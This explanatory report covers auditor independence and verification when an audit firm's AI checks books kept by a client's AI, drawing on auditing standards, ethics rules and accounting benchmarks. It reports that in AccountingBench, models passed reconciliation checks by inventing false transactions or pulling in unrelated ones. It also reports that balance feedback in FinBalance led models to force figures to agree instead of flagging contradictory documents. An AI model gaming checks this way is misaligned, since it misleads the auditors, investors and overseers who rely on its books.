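# Independence and verification when an auditor's AI checks accounts kept by a client's AI

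## What a financial audit does, and where AI enters on both sides

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Management prepares the statements and the auditor tests them. According to *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an audit is meant to give the public assurance beyond management's own word. Shareholders and lenders who will never see the company's invoices depend on that assurance.

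Both sides of an audit now use AI. Companies use AI systems, here called the client AI, to take orders, post entries and reconcile accounts. Audit firms use their own systems, here called the audit AI, to examine the resulting books. Whether the audit AI can verify the client AI's work depends on what verification means in accounting, which a single sale can illustrate.

### One sale, from contract to accounts

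Suppose a pump manufacturer agrees in November to sell a water utility 40 pumps with two years of maintenance for a total of $120,000. On 1 December it delivers the pumps, starts the maintenance and invoices the utility for the full sum. It receives half the money on 20 December, and its financial year ends on 31 December. How much revenue from the sale should it record for that year?

Under IFRS 15, the IFRS Foundation's international standard on revenue, a company records revenue as it transfers goods or services to the customer, in the amount it expects to receive for them. The American standard is nearly the same. IAS Plus' *IFRS 15*, a summary for accountants, lists five steps: identify the contract, identify the separate promises in it (the "performance obligations"), determine the price, allocate the price among the promises, and recognise each promise's share as revenue when or as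 the company fulfils that promise.

The pump contract covers both pumps and maintenance. Say the manufacturer would charge $108,000 for the pumps alone and $27,000 for the maintenance alone. The pumps are 80% of the $135,000 total, so the manufacturer assigns them 80% of the contract price, or $96,000. It assigns the remaining $24,000 to the maintenance, at $1,000 a month. By 31 December it has delivered the pumps and one month of service, so its revenue is $97,000. It still owes the utility 23 months of service, and it records the $23,000 for those months as a liability.

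A bookkeeper, human or otherwise, records all this in journal entries. Each is one recorded change to the books, with equal debits and credits. Leaving aside sales tax and the cost of the pumps, the sale needs three:

| Date | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Receivables $120,000 | Revenue $96,000; contract liability $24,000 |
| 20 December | Cash $60,000 | Receivables $60,000 |
| 31 December | Contract liability $1,000 | Revenue $1,000 |

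The entries go into the general ledger, the complete record of the company's transactions by account, and the company prepares its financial statements from the ledger's totals. Checking that debits equal credits catches arithmetic errors and little else. If the bookkeeper had wrongly credited the whole $120,000 to revenue on 1 December, the entry would still have balanced.

### What the auditor has to establish

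The auditor gives an opinion on the financial statements as a whole. *AS 1000* (2024) sets out the general duties of auditors of US-listed companies, who are regulated by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It sets the aim of an audit as reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of the people who read them. If a manufacturer with revenue of $500 million misread a standard maintenance clause in one contract and overstated the sale by $23,000, readers' decisions would not change. The same mistake in 1,000 such contracts would overstate revenue by $23 million, which very likely would affect their decisions.

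Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to a suitably low level. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* sets the same test for audits under international rules, and explains that assurance cannot be absolute because audits have inherent limitations.

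Auditors reduce the risk by gathering audit evidence, the information on which they base their opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, which means its relevance and reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Under the standard, obtaining more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for its poor quality, a rule that is highly relevant to automated auditing.

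Auditors gather evidence about a sale in two ways, and most audits use both. They can test the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing or catching errors. For instance, the pump maker's software might block the posting of an invoice until the warehouse has recorded a dispatch, and the auditor would check that the block works. They can also run a substantive test, which checks the recorded amount directly.

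Substantive work on the pump sale could begin with the auditor reading the contract to see what the company promised. The auditor compares the quantities and prices on the invoice with the order and the dispatch note, and redoes the arithmetic. To check the $60,000 still outstanding at the year end, the auditor can write to the utility and ask it to confirm the debt directly to the auditor. When the statements are ready, the auditor can compare the year's revenue with an independent estimate, such as pumps shipped multiplied by average price, and investigate any large difference. The auditor will also question the company's staff throughout, but under the PCAOB's standard their answers are never sufficient evidence by themselves.

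Each of these procedures supports some particular claim about the sale. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, teaches trainee auditors a list of such claims, known as assertions, together with typical tests. Five of them concern how a company records a transaction:

| Assertion | For the pump sale | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The utility really ordered and received the pumps | Start from the ledger entry and go back to the invoice, dispatch note and order |
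| Completeness | The ledger omits no sale of this kind | Start from customer orders and go forward to dispatch notes, invoices and the ledger |
| Accuracy | The pumps' share of the price is $96,000 | Redo the calculation from the contract |
| Cut-off | The company delivered the pumps before the year end | Compare the last dispatch notes of December with the sales recorded |
| Classification | The credit went to revenue and to the contract liability, and to no other account | Check the invoice's posting against the ledger accounts |

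The tests for occurrence and completeness run in opposite directions because an auditor who starts from the ledger can discover that a recorded sale never happened, but won't find a sale that nobody recorded. Software that reads every line of the ledger has the same limitation.

### Who hires the auditor

The company under audit pays for the audit, so the law has to keep its managers from choosing a lenient auditor. Under *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints the audit firm, sets its pay, oversees its work, and settles disagreements between the firm and management over financial reporting. The firm reports directly to the committee, whose members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company.

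Some companies also have internal auditors, who review whether reporting processes and controls work as designed, for the company's own benefit. PwC's *In-depth guide to public company auditing* notes that the audit committee often oversees this group too. The pump maker's internal auditors might find in June that sales staff can override the dispatch check, and tell the committee. Only the external auditor gives a public opinion on the accounts, and it must be independent of the company to do so.

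### Where AI acts on the same sale

Most of the newer systems on both sides contain a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of text. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, lists dependence on training data among the models' basic limitations, because the output may be incomplete, biased or out of date if the data are. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, without instruction at each step. It typically combines one or more language models with ordinary software such as calculators, databases and email. The Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit* explains that older automation followed fixed steps and failed when those steps changed, while an agent can evaluate the result of each step and then decide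 on the next. A person may still set the goal or approve the agent's actions at chosen points.

On the client's side, an agent can be at work before there is a sale. Suppose the utility emails the pump maker to ask for a price. Microsoft sells a Sales Order Agent as part of Business Central, its business software for small and mid-sized companies. Microsoft says the agent reads the email, identifies the customer and the items, checks that they are available, and prepares a quote and a reply for staff to review. The agent also creates, validates and updates the sales order, according to Microsoft's *The era of agentic business applications arrives at Convergence 2025* (2025). For later steps, Microsoft describes custom agents that create journal entries when triggered by an event such as the dispatch of the pumps, a ready-made agent that matches ledgers, and an assistant that analyses deviations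 in the figures. A company that used all of these would have AI at nearly every point where the auditor looks for evidence: the order, the entry, the reconciliation, and the explanation of why December's revenue went up.

The auditor also has tools for many of the same points. The FRC's guidance describes a hypothetical firm whose tool reads a client's sales contracts and picks out those with a higher risk of misstated revenue. A language model extracts the relevant terms. Some, such as a refund clause, are warning signs in themselves, while others need evaluation, such as whether the contract contains distinct performance obligations. A separate component then computes a risk score, and the auditor tests a sample made up of the contracts that score above a threshold. The pump contract, which includes maintenance in a single price, should score high. In the FRC's example, the auditor checks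 whether the overall result fits what they know of the company but does not review each contract's score. If the tool misses the maintenance clause, possibly nobody on the audit will read it.

Earlier FRC guidance gives the example of a tool that searches the ledger for journal entries that are unusual relative to the rest. Such a tool could well find one odd entry for pumps. It is less suited to finding an error that the client's AI has made in the same way 1,000 times, because entries with that error would no longer be unusual.

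Agents may also take over some of the correspondence. Jessie Kanter, a partner at the New York accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, told the Journal of Accountancy that a set of agents at the firm could soon fill in a workpaper from the client's ledger, send a confirmation form to the bank, compare the bank's reply with the workpaper, and call in a person if the two don't match. In the example, these steps would test the cash balance that includes the utility's $60,000.

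The largest firms are building agents into their audit platforms. Alkan (2026) reports that EY's platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year. In April 2026 the firm gave part of that work to agents, which can assign tasks, raise review notes and send requests to clients. EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG has already run a trial audit of a FTSE 250 company with AI. *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that people still had to intervene. The firms present testing whole populations of data instead of samples as the main change in method. The PCAOB's evidence standard already allows this, and one example it gives of when an auditor might test every item is when software can effectively apply a procedure to all of them.

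Alkan points out that people easily confuse auditors using AI with auditors having to audit the AI that their clients use. The pump sale involves both. The client AI drafts the order and posts the entry, and the audit AI decides whether anyone should take a closer look.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether the audit AI is "independent" of the client AI may mean any of three things, and answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

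One question is whether the auditor is free of conflicts of interest, which is what the profession means by independence. The PCAOB requires independence in fact and in appearance, and an auditor fails this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The requirement concerns the firm's interests and relationships, such as whether the audit firm helped build the system that booked the pump sale.

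Another question is whether the audit AI makes different mistakes from the client AI. Suppose the client AI mistakes the two years of maintenance for an ordinary product warranty, which would not count as a separate promise, and books all $120,000 as revenue on delivery. An audit AI built on the same language model might misread the clause in the same way and pass the entry, even if the audit firm had no conflicts of interest. This would be a shared error, which the audit AI fails to catch because it would have made the same mistake.

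The last is whether the audit AI can reach evidence that the client AI did not make. If the pumps never left the warehouse but the client AI produced the order, dispatch note, invoice and ledger entry, the four records will agree with one another. Even an audit AI that has nothing in common with the client's and reads every contract correctly would not find the problem by reading them more carefully. A letter from the utility or a count of the pumps in the warehouse might expose it. But outside evidence also has limits. In the warranty case, the utility would truthfully confirm that it owed $60,000, and the company's revenue would still be $23,000 too high.

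## How AI-run accounting makes entries, and how it makes errors

The misread maintenance clause is an error at one of the many steps in a company's accounting. Most companies go through all of these steps every month in a routine called the close, which ends with a finished set of accounts. How easily an auditor can find a mistake depends on the step where it arose and how the later steps processed it.

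### The monthly close, step by step

In many finance departments, AI already classifies transactions, writes journal entries, performs reconciliations and drafts explanations of changes in the figures, according to Goel (2026), in *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here's What that Means for Auditors*. Goel runs Maxima, which sells AI software for this work. With AI at every stage, a close would look roughly like this:

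| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Invoices, contracts, emails, bank statements | Names, dates, amounts and terms as data | A dropped row, a missing minus sign, an overlooked clause |
| Matching | Orders, delivery records, invoices, payments | Groups of records that belong together, and a list of leftovers | A payment matched to a different invoice for the same amount |
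| Classifying | A transaction and the company's list of accounts | An account for each amount | A repair treated as new equipment |
| Posting | Classified amounts and the company's accounting policies | Journal entries | A duplicate entry, or one in the wrong month |
| Accruing | Contracts, past bills, the cut-off date | Estimated entries for costs that have no bill yet | A forgotten cost, or an estimate from an outdated pattern |
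| Reconciling | Two records of the same balance | A list of differences and corrections | An entry whose only purpose is to remove a difference |
| Explaining variances | This month's figures, earlier months, the budget | A written reason for each large change | A reason that fits the figures but is not the real one |
| Drafting disclosures | Ledger totals, contracts, last year's notes | Notes to the financial statements | Last year's wording for facts that have changed |

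In December the pump maker orders 600 castings from a foundry at $70 each. The foundry delivers 580 but bills for all 600, or $42,000. The client AI compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's receipt, a check that accountants call a three-way match. If the AI reads the documents correctly, the company records $40,600 and queries the other $1,400. If it misreads the receipt as 600, all three documents appear to agree and the company records 20 castings that it doesn't have.

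If a factory's electricity bill for December won't arrive until January, the company has to estimate the cost and record it as an accrual. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of 200 AI agents for large companies, 69 of them for finance. One of the finance agents prepares accruals from business rules, past patterns and the cut-off date. Past patterns would mislead it if the factory had run an extra shift in December.

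The later steps work mainly with the output of the earlier ones, which limits the errors they can catch. A bank reconciliation will find a payment that the client AI entered twice, but not the misread maintenance clause, because the company has the utility's $60,000 in the bank however it divides the contract price. An agent that explains variances might then attribute December's higher revenue to strong pump shipments, which would be partly true. When another agent drafts the note on services the company still owes its customers, it will leave out the 23 months of maintenance because the ledger contains no liability for them. The ledger, the commentary and the notes will then agree with one another because they all reflect the same error.

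### Fixed rules and language-model steps

Some of these steps don't need a language model. An ordinary program can match records by order number, redo the arithmetic and reject an entry whose debits and credits differ. It applies fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. A faulty rule causes the same error in every case it covers, and an accountant can prevent that error in all future cases by correcting the rule.

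A language model generates its output piece by piece from probabilities, often with some randomness, so it may post the same invoice to different accounts on two runs. The result can also change with a new model version or with different text supplied alongside the invoice. Goel advises auditors to find out early whether an AI system followed predefined logic, which is consistent and testable, or interpreted the data freely, which can introduce details with no basis in the records.

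Most real systems mix the two. In a common design, the language model reads the contract and a program does the calculation. This makes the arithmetic dependable, but the model can still misread the contract. If it identifies only one promise in the pump contract, the program will allocate 100% of the price to that promise, even if the contract contains others.

Developers can also restrict the model to accounts on the client's list. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test by Digits, an accounting-software company, on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of 19 general-purpose models classified more than 70% correctly. Digits' own product, which blocks any account not on the list, scored higher. The comparison favours the company that ran it, and models have improved since, but the method makes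 sense. However, because blocking invalid accounts removes the errors that anyone would notice, it leaves auditors with the less obvious ones, in which the model chose the wrong account from the list.

### How far companies have gone

The accounting firm BDO polled 200 finance leaders for its 2026 Audit Innovation Survey. BDO's *Beyond adoption* reports that 99% of them said their organisation uses AI to generate or inform at least one financial estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews. Examples include forecasts, tax calculations, valuations and impairment assessments, which test whether an asset has lost value. A single use is enough to count, and "inform" could cover a manager who asked a chatbot about one assumption. Still, the figure shows that organisations use AI in the parts of the accounts that depend most on judgment, not just for data entry.

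In BDO's survey, 95% of respondents feel very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated figures to their auditor and support them, but only 49% have the documentation and processes to substantiate all of their AI-assisted outputs. At least 46% therefore feel prepared but could not substantiate all of their outputs. BDO also found that 86% worry that overreliance on AI could reduce human judgment.

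BDO's previous survey asked about tasks instead. Half of the finance leaders used AI to automate data entry, according to The Accountant, a trade publication. The questions differ too much for the two surveys to show a trend.

Other 2026 surveys also find wide use of AI. WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026) reports that 86% of 431 finance leaders actively use AI tools. About a third have fully integrated agents into financial planning and analysis, where a mistake affects a forecast but not necessarily the ledger. KPMG (2026) expects 93% of US companies to be deploying or scaling AI in their finance functions within 18 months. These figures don't show how many companies let AI post entries that no person approves, which an auditor would want to know.

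### A year of real books: AccountingBench

In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of how well models keep a company's books over time. The test used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books month after month, and the researchers compared their balances with a certified public accountant's.

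Public Accountant quotes the researchers' finding that in the first month the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Every model then accumulated errors, until overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some errors were misclassifications. Others arose when a model recorded transactions before it had made sense of the source data and could not correct them later. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake in January was still in the books in June, along with any entries the model had since made to compensate for it.

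The models nevertheless kept passing Penrose's reconciliation checks. A copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage includes Penrose's explanation that a model could satisfy a check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". The researchers had explicitly told the models not to do this. Commenters in the discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers also force accounts to balance, using what the trade calls plug entries. But an auditor who finds a plug entry made by a human bookkeeper can ask that person about it.

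AccountingBench covered one company and models from mid-2025, so its error rates are out of date. The way the models passed the checks will remain a useful warning for longer, because it resulted from what the checks rewarded as well as from the models' weaknesses. A reconciliation tests whether two numbers agree, and false entries can make them agree just as correct ones can.

### What newer models get right and wrong

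*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, run in July 2026. Mercor, which builds AI benchmarks, developed it with the finance-software company Ramp. Accounting experts created ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end, and wrote 160 tasks in reconciliation, data entry, variance analysis, and schedules and accruals. The model receives a short request, as an accountant would, and has to find the relevant files itself. A separate AI grades the answer against about 14 criteria per task. Its grades matched those of human experts on 97% of the criteria.

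Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Every model did worst, or tied for its worst, on schedules and accruals, which call for the most judgment. Claude Fable 5 met only 11.8% of the criteria with a spending limit of $1 per task, against 55.2% with a limit of $50. Two companies using the same model could therefore get books of very different quality if they set different limits.

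Benchek and colleagues also ran each model eight times on every task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 completed the largest share of tasks perfectly at least once, at 21.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the largest share perfectly all eight times, at 2.6%. A program with fixed rules would score the same on both measures, because it would solve a task either every time or never. An auditor who sees the client's AI handle a transaction correctly once therefore has only weak evidence that it will handle the next transaction of the same kind correctly.

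Absolute scores on this benchmark probably understate how well models do routine work, because its makers selected companies whose tasks had been hard for three earlier models. Scores have also risen quickly. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon now meets 71.5% of the criteria and Claude Fable 5.2 meets 70.4%. The current version has 100 tasks instead of 160, which may explain part of the rise since July. Even so, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

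Results from DualEntry, another accounting-software company, suggest that models handle single steps much better than a whole month-end close. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classifying transactions and 92% on writing journal entries, but 50% on the full close. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports that no model scored above 85% overall in a later round of the same test.

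Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models to find out why they failed. Reasoning errors were the main cause in 59% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, and none of the failures came from misusing the software. Typically the model found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but later used the wrong basis or authority. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven cases a model worked something out correctly and then dropped or contradicted it.

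None of this repeats Penrose's experiment with better models. APEX-Accounting covers each company at only one month-end, so it can't show whether errors still build up over a year.

### Checks that reward agreement

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel to AccountingBench's false transactions. It tested six models on bundles of invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents from fictional businesses. The models had to write journal entries, cite the supporting documents for each and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted one another, for example because an invoice total didn't add up. The correct response in those cases was to flag the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet.

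On the other 480 bundles, the best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Several models wrote better entries than that measure suggests, because some of their balance sheets were wrong only in the addition. DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet for 7% of the bundles, but when the researchers ran its entries through ordinary ledger software, 47% of the balance sheets came out right. Companies have ledger software to do the adding, so the 47% figure is more relevant. None of the six models tested is among the strongest today.

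As a remedy, Tumpati and colleagues used the ledger software to show a model where its balance sheet differed from its own entries, and let it revise once. For three of the models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But on the contradictory bundles, the same feedback made the models worse at identifying the contradiction. The drop was 52 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last could be chance. The researchers conclude that the feedback pushed the models towards reconciling the figures when they should have questioned the documents. A client that adds automatic balance checks to its AI may therefore get books that balance more often but fewer warnings about contradictory documents.

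### What AI does better than bookkeepers

AI avoids some of the mistakes that human bookkeepers make. The accounting firm Grant Thornton lists calculation errors, oversights and inconsistent application of rules among the risks that automation reduces. Goel points out that a well-configured system can apply one rule across 100,000 rows, and can automatically log its data sources, changes to its rules and any overrides by staff. With spreadsheets and emails, auditors often have to reconstruct how someone arrived at a figure, and sometimes nobody wrote the reasoning down.

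Researchers at Stanford and MIT studied accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools in practice. According to Public Accountant, these accountants finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average, and their ledgers contained 12% more detail. Quality did not fall, and in many cases it improved. The accountants were still checking the work, so the study is better evidence for using AI alongside a bookkeeper than for replacing one. The benchmarks compare the work of AI alone with an expert's answer, but they don't measure how often an ordinary bookkeeper with a deadline would have got the same task wrong.

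### When agents rely on one another

The errors discussed so far come from one system at one step. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) examines what happens when companies connect several agents. A single agent might perform a three-way match. In a workflow, an "orchestrator" agent assigns specialised agents to perform the match, research discrepancies and message suppliers, then sends the resolved case for final approval.

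KPMG warns that errors could cascade through such a workflow. An agent may rely on another agent's flawed result because checking it is not part of its task, or it may find some reason to treat the result as correct. If the matching agent in the castings case misread the warehouse receipt as 600, it would report no discrepancy. The research agent would then have nothing to investigate, the supplier agent would not write to the foundry, and the approver would see a clean match. The one misreading would disable every step that could have caught it, and the workflow's records would show that all of them ran normally.

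KPMG's other concern is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person both makes and approves an entry. At the pump maker, a bookkeeper might prepare the entry for the utility's contract, and the financial controller might approve it. Fraud would then require two people to collude, and an honest mistake would have to get past two people with different training and habits. Companies enforce the rule through their software, which blocks the user who created an entry from approving it.

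An agentic workflow can comply with those settings and still defeat their purpose. If the company gives one agent permission to prepare entries and another permission to approve them, the software counts them as two separate users. But if both agents run on the same language model, the approving agent is likely to interpret the maintenance clause the same way as the preparing agent and approve the entry. KPMG writes that a flaw in a shared model can affect all the agents at once, whereas a team of people has diverse perspectives that act as a natural check. The audit AI can also repeat the client AI's errors if both run on the same model.

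If several agents share one login, the audit trail may also not show which of them posted an entry. KPMG recommends traceable actions, access limited to what each agent needs, approval points with accountable people, and automatic cut-offs that stop a workflow when something looks wrong. It also suggests that managers ask whether their agents share a model, and whether the orchestrator can switch models by itself. KPMG describes possible failures but does not count actual cases, so it remains unclear how often agents in real companies accept one another's errors.

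### Why plausible errors are harder to audit

Crude errors are comparatively easy to find. An entry that doesn't balance, an account that doesn't exist or a sale of $1.2 million to a customer who normally spends $12,000 will fail an automatic check or stand out from the other entries. Most of the errors left after automatic checks look like correct entries.

One APEX-Accounting task shows how convincing an AI's accounting errors can be. A law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense instead of as an asset in its account for costs advanced to clients. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile that account. The firm's detailed record of advances and its general ledger both showed a zero balance because the fees were missing from each. The model reported that the two agreed, found a $2,950 labelling mistake, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had retrieved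 the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document that set out how the firm could recover the costs. Benchek and colleagues note that the model treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

An auditor might do the same, because agreement between records is usually evidence. When a salesperson writes the order, a warehouse worker signs the dispatch note and a clerk enters the sale, all three would have to make compatible mistakes for the records to agree on something false. Agreement is much weaker evidence when one client AI has produced all the records, as in the earlier case of the undelivered pumps. Grant Thornton warns of a "false sense of precision" when automated results look consistent and data-driven.

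References to source documents can mislead in a similar way. In one part of the *FinBalance* test that used Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions to cite correctly reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points. An auditor who followed such a reference would find a genuine invoice, possibly from the right supplier, that did not support the entry. Software that only checks whether each entry has a document attached would pass the entry.

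Sampling catches consistent errors more easily than occasional ones. A tired bookkeeper may misread three maintenance contracts out of 1,000, and an auditor who tests 25 of them will probably miss all three. If the client AI has misread all 1,000, any contract the auditor picks will be one it misread, and finding one error exposes the other 999. The auditor will find it only if the person or audit AI checking the contract reads the clause correctly.

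## What auditor independence requires when both sides use AI

An auditor who reads the maintenance clause correctly must also be willing to report the mistake. Correcting it would reduce the pump maker's profit, so its managers may well resist. If the audit firm had sold them the AI that misread the clause, reporting the mistake would also mean admitting that the firm's product had failed. Independence rules aim to keep auditors out of such positions.

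### Independence of mind and of appearance

Auditors have independence of mind if they can reach a conclusion free of influences that would compromise their judgment. Outsiders can't observe this, so the rules also require independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would consider the auditor independent. An audit partner who owned shares in the pump maker might judge its revenue fairly, but the firm would still break the rules because investors couldn't know that.

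The UK FRC's *The objective, reasonable and informed third party test* (2024) describes this outsider as someone who understands the roles of auditors, boards and managers but is not an auditor. An informed investor or shareholder is the closest match. A firm therefore can't defend a business tie on the grounds that other audit firms consider it normal.

Four kinds of threat matter most for AI:

| Threat | What could bias the auditor | Example |
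|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The firm stands to gain or lose from the result | The firm hopes to sell the pump maker an AI system after the audit |
| Self-review | The auditor has to judge the firm's own earlier work | The firm's consultants configured the AI that posts sales |
| Management | The firm makes decisions that belong to the client's managers | The firm's agent decides how the pump maker divides contract prices |
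| Familiarity | The auditor grows too close to the managers to challenge them | The firm sends the finance director business tips from its AI every week |

The rulebooks also list advocacy, where the auditor argues the client's case to others, and intimidation, where the auditor fears the client's reaction. All these threats concern the firm and its people. Although an audit AI has no shares or career of its own, a firm with a conflict of interest still chooses the tool, sets its thresholds and decides what to do about exceptions (the items the tool flags).

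### The rulebooks

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that professional bodies in many countries build on. ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* stresses that the code applies whatever technology is used. IESBA has also revised the code to address technology, and the revised independence rules apply to audits of periods that began on or after 15 December 2024.

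*Applying the Code's Conceptual Framework to Independence* (2023), a staff guide from IESBA and its Australian counterpart, APESB, explains how the revised rules work. Before a firm sells an audit client any other service, it has to check whether the service would create a self-review threat. A service creates this threat if its results might form part of the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, or affect them, and if the audit team will also evaluate or rely on judgments the firm made, or work it did, in providing the service.

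The firm may not provide such a service to "public interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers, even if the effect on the accounts is immaterial. For other clients, the firm may provide it only if it finds adequate safeguards. Under the revisions, a firm that sells, resells or licenses technology that performs a service for a client must also apply these rules, as if its own staff were performing the service.

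The code also prohibits a firm from taking on management responsibility for any audit client, public or private. The client's management must make all the decisions that are its responsibility, including those about the company's technology.

In July 2026, IESBA (2026) released a staff publication on emerging technologies and announced that the next one would address AI. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) summarises it. The publication names seven characteristics that can create ethical problems, including opacity, autonomy, and scalability, which can amplify a system's existing errors. Its guidance is that accountants should understand a tool well enough to judge whether they can rely on its output, and reassess it when the supplier changes the software, which suppliers sometimes do without being fully open about it. Accountants on both sides of an audit have to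 follow this guidance, since the IESBA code also covers those who work in companies. The UK and Irish professional bodies are preparing their own statement. The current draft, CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), builds on the IESBA code and covers autonomous agents.

Auditors of US-listed companies must follow the SEC's Rule 2-01. Its general standard is the same reasonable-investor test as the PCAOB's. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives the audit firm an interest that it shares with the client or that conflicts with the client's, makes the firm audit its own work, has the firm act as the client's management or employee, or makes the firm the client's advocate. The rule also specifically prohibits the firm from keeping an audit client's books or designing its financial information systems, among other things, and Congress has put both prohibitions into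 law.

The UK has its own Ethical Standard, which is stricter than the IESBA code when the client is a public interest entity. The FRC's *Revised Ethical Standard* (2016) listed the services that auditors could not sell to these clients, whereas later editions list the few that they can, mostly work that the law requires or that is closely related to the audit. According to the FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment*, one aim of the latest revision was to take account of changes to the IESBA code.

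Auditors of most private companies in the US follow the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence rules*, Cohn (2026) reported at the end of August that the institute was considering how private equity and technology affect those rules. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member now at the company Oath Verified, believes the AICPA should hear more from technology companies. Private equity and technology could also combine to threaten independence. If an investment fund owned both part of an accounting firm's business and the maker of a client's AI, the firm would have a reason to scrutinize that AI's work less strictly.

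### The FRC's guidance of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published the most specific guidance so far on AI and auditor independence, listed on its *Ethical Guidance* page as "Ethics and Technology". It covers two activities: telling the audited entity's managers or board what the auditor's technology has found, and giving them access to the technology so that they can generate insights themselves.

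The FRC's guidance is non-authoritative, so it explains how the existing Ethical Standard applies and adds no requirements. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the FRC wrote the guidance because auditors had asked for help with specific situations, often involving technology. The FRC expects auditors to share more insights in future and doesn't discourage this. The benefits it mentions include identifying risks of material misstatement and ways to strengthen a company's internal controls.

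The FRC considers the risk to independence greater when the work behind an insight was not part of the audit. Suppose the audit AI reads all of the pump maker's sales contracts to test revenue, and finds both the misread maintenance clauses and that water utilities pay later than factories. Both findings come from audit work. If the firm then analyzes which customers would accept higher prices, it is doing work the audit did not need.

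*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the four threats. A management threat arises if the auditor, through its insights, in effect takes part in running the company. A self-review threat arises if the company builds one of those insights into its accounts or controls and the auditor then has to test the result.

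The self-interest threat depends partly on where the insight came from. If the auditor used emerging or proprietary technology that the company lacks, an outsider might think the firm was demonstrating it as a "basis for winning future work". Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reads the guidance as a warning to firms not to overhype their AI to sell more services. The familiarity threat depends more on the topic and how often the auditor offers insights. An auditor who regularly offers insights on matters unrelated to the audit, such as the pricing analysis, may look too close to management.

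Auditing standards require auditors to tell the board about certain matters, such as significant findings and deficiencies in internal control. According to Wraight, the FRC does not regard this as a separate service or a threat to independence. Under the guidance, auditors also don't have to document a formal assessment for every insight, and they may often need no formal review for insights from work that supports the audit opinion. The pump maker's auditor can therefore report the misread clauses, but it should consider whether sharing the pricing analysis would threaten its independence, especially if it plans to send one every month.

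The guidance covers what the auditor gives the client, such as tools and advice, but not the suppliers from which the two sides buy their AI.

### If the audit firm built or sold the client AI

Suppose the audit firm's consultants designed the AI that posts the pump maker's sales. Its output goes straight into the ledger, which the audit team tests, so the answer to both of the IESBA code's questions is yes. If the pump maker is listed, the firm can't do this design work and remain the company's auditor.

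APESB and IESBA work through a similar example without AI. A company with a single IT employee asks its auditor to connect its sales and purchasing software to the general ledger. The fee is large compared with the audit fee, which creates self-interest and intimidation threats, but the partner might find these acceptable because the project lasts only a year. If the company is a public interest entity, however, the firm must refuse because of the self-review threat, even if the company's managers make every decision themselves.

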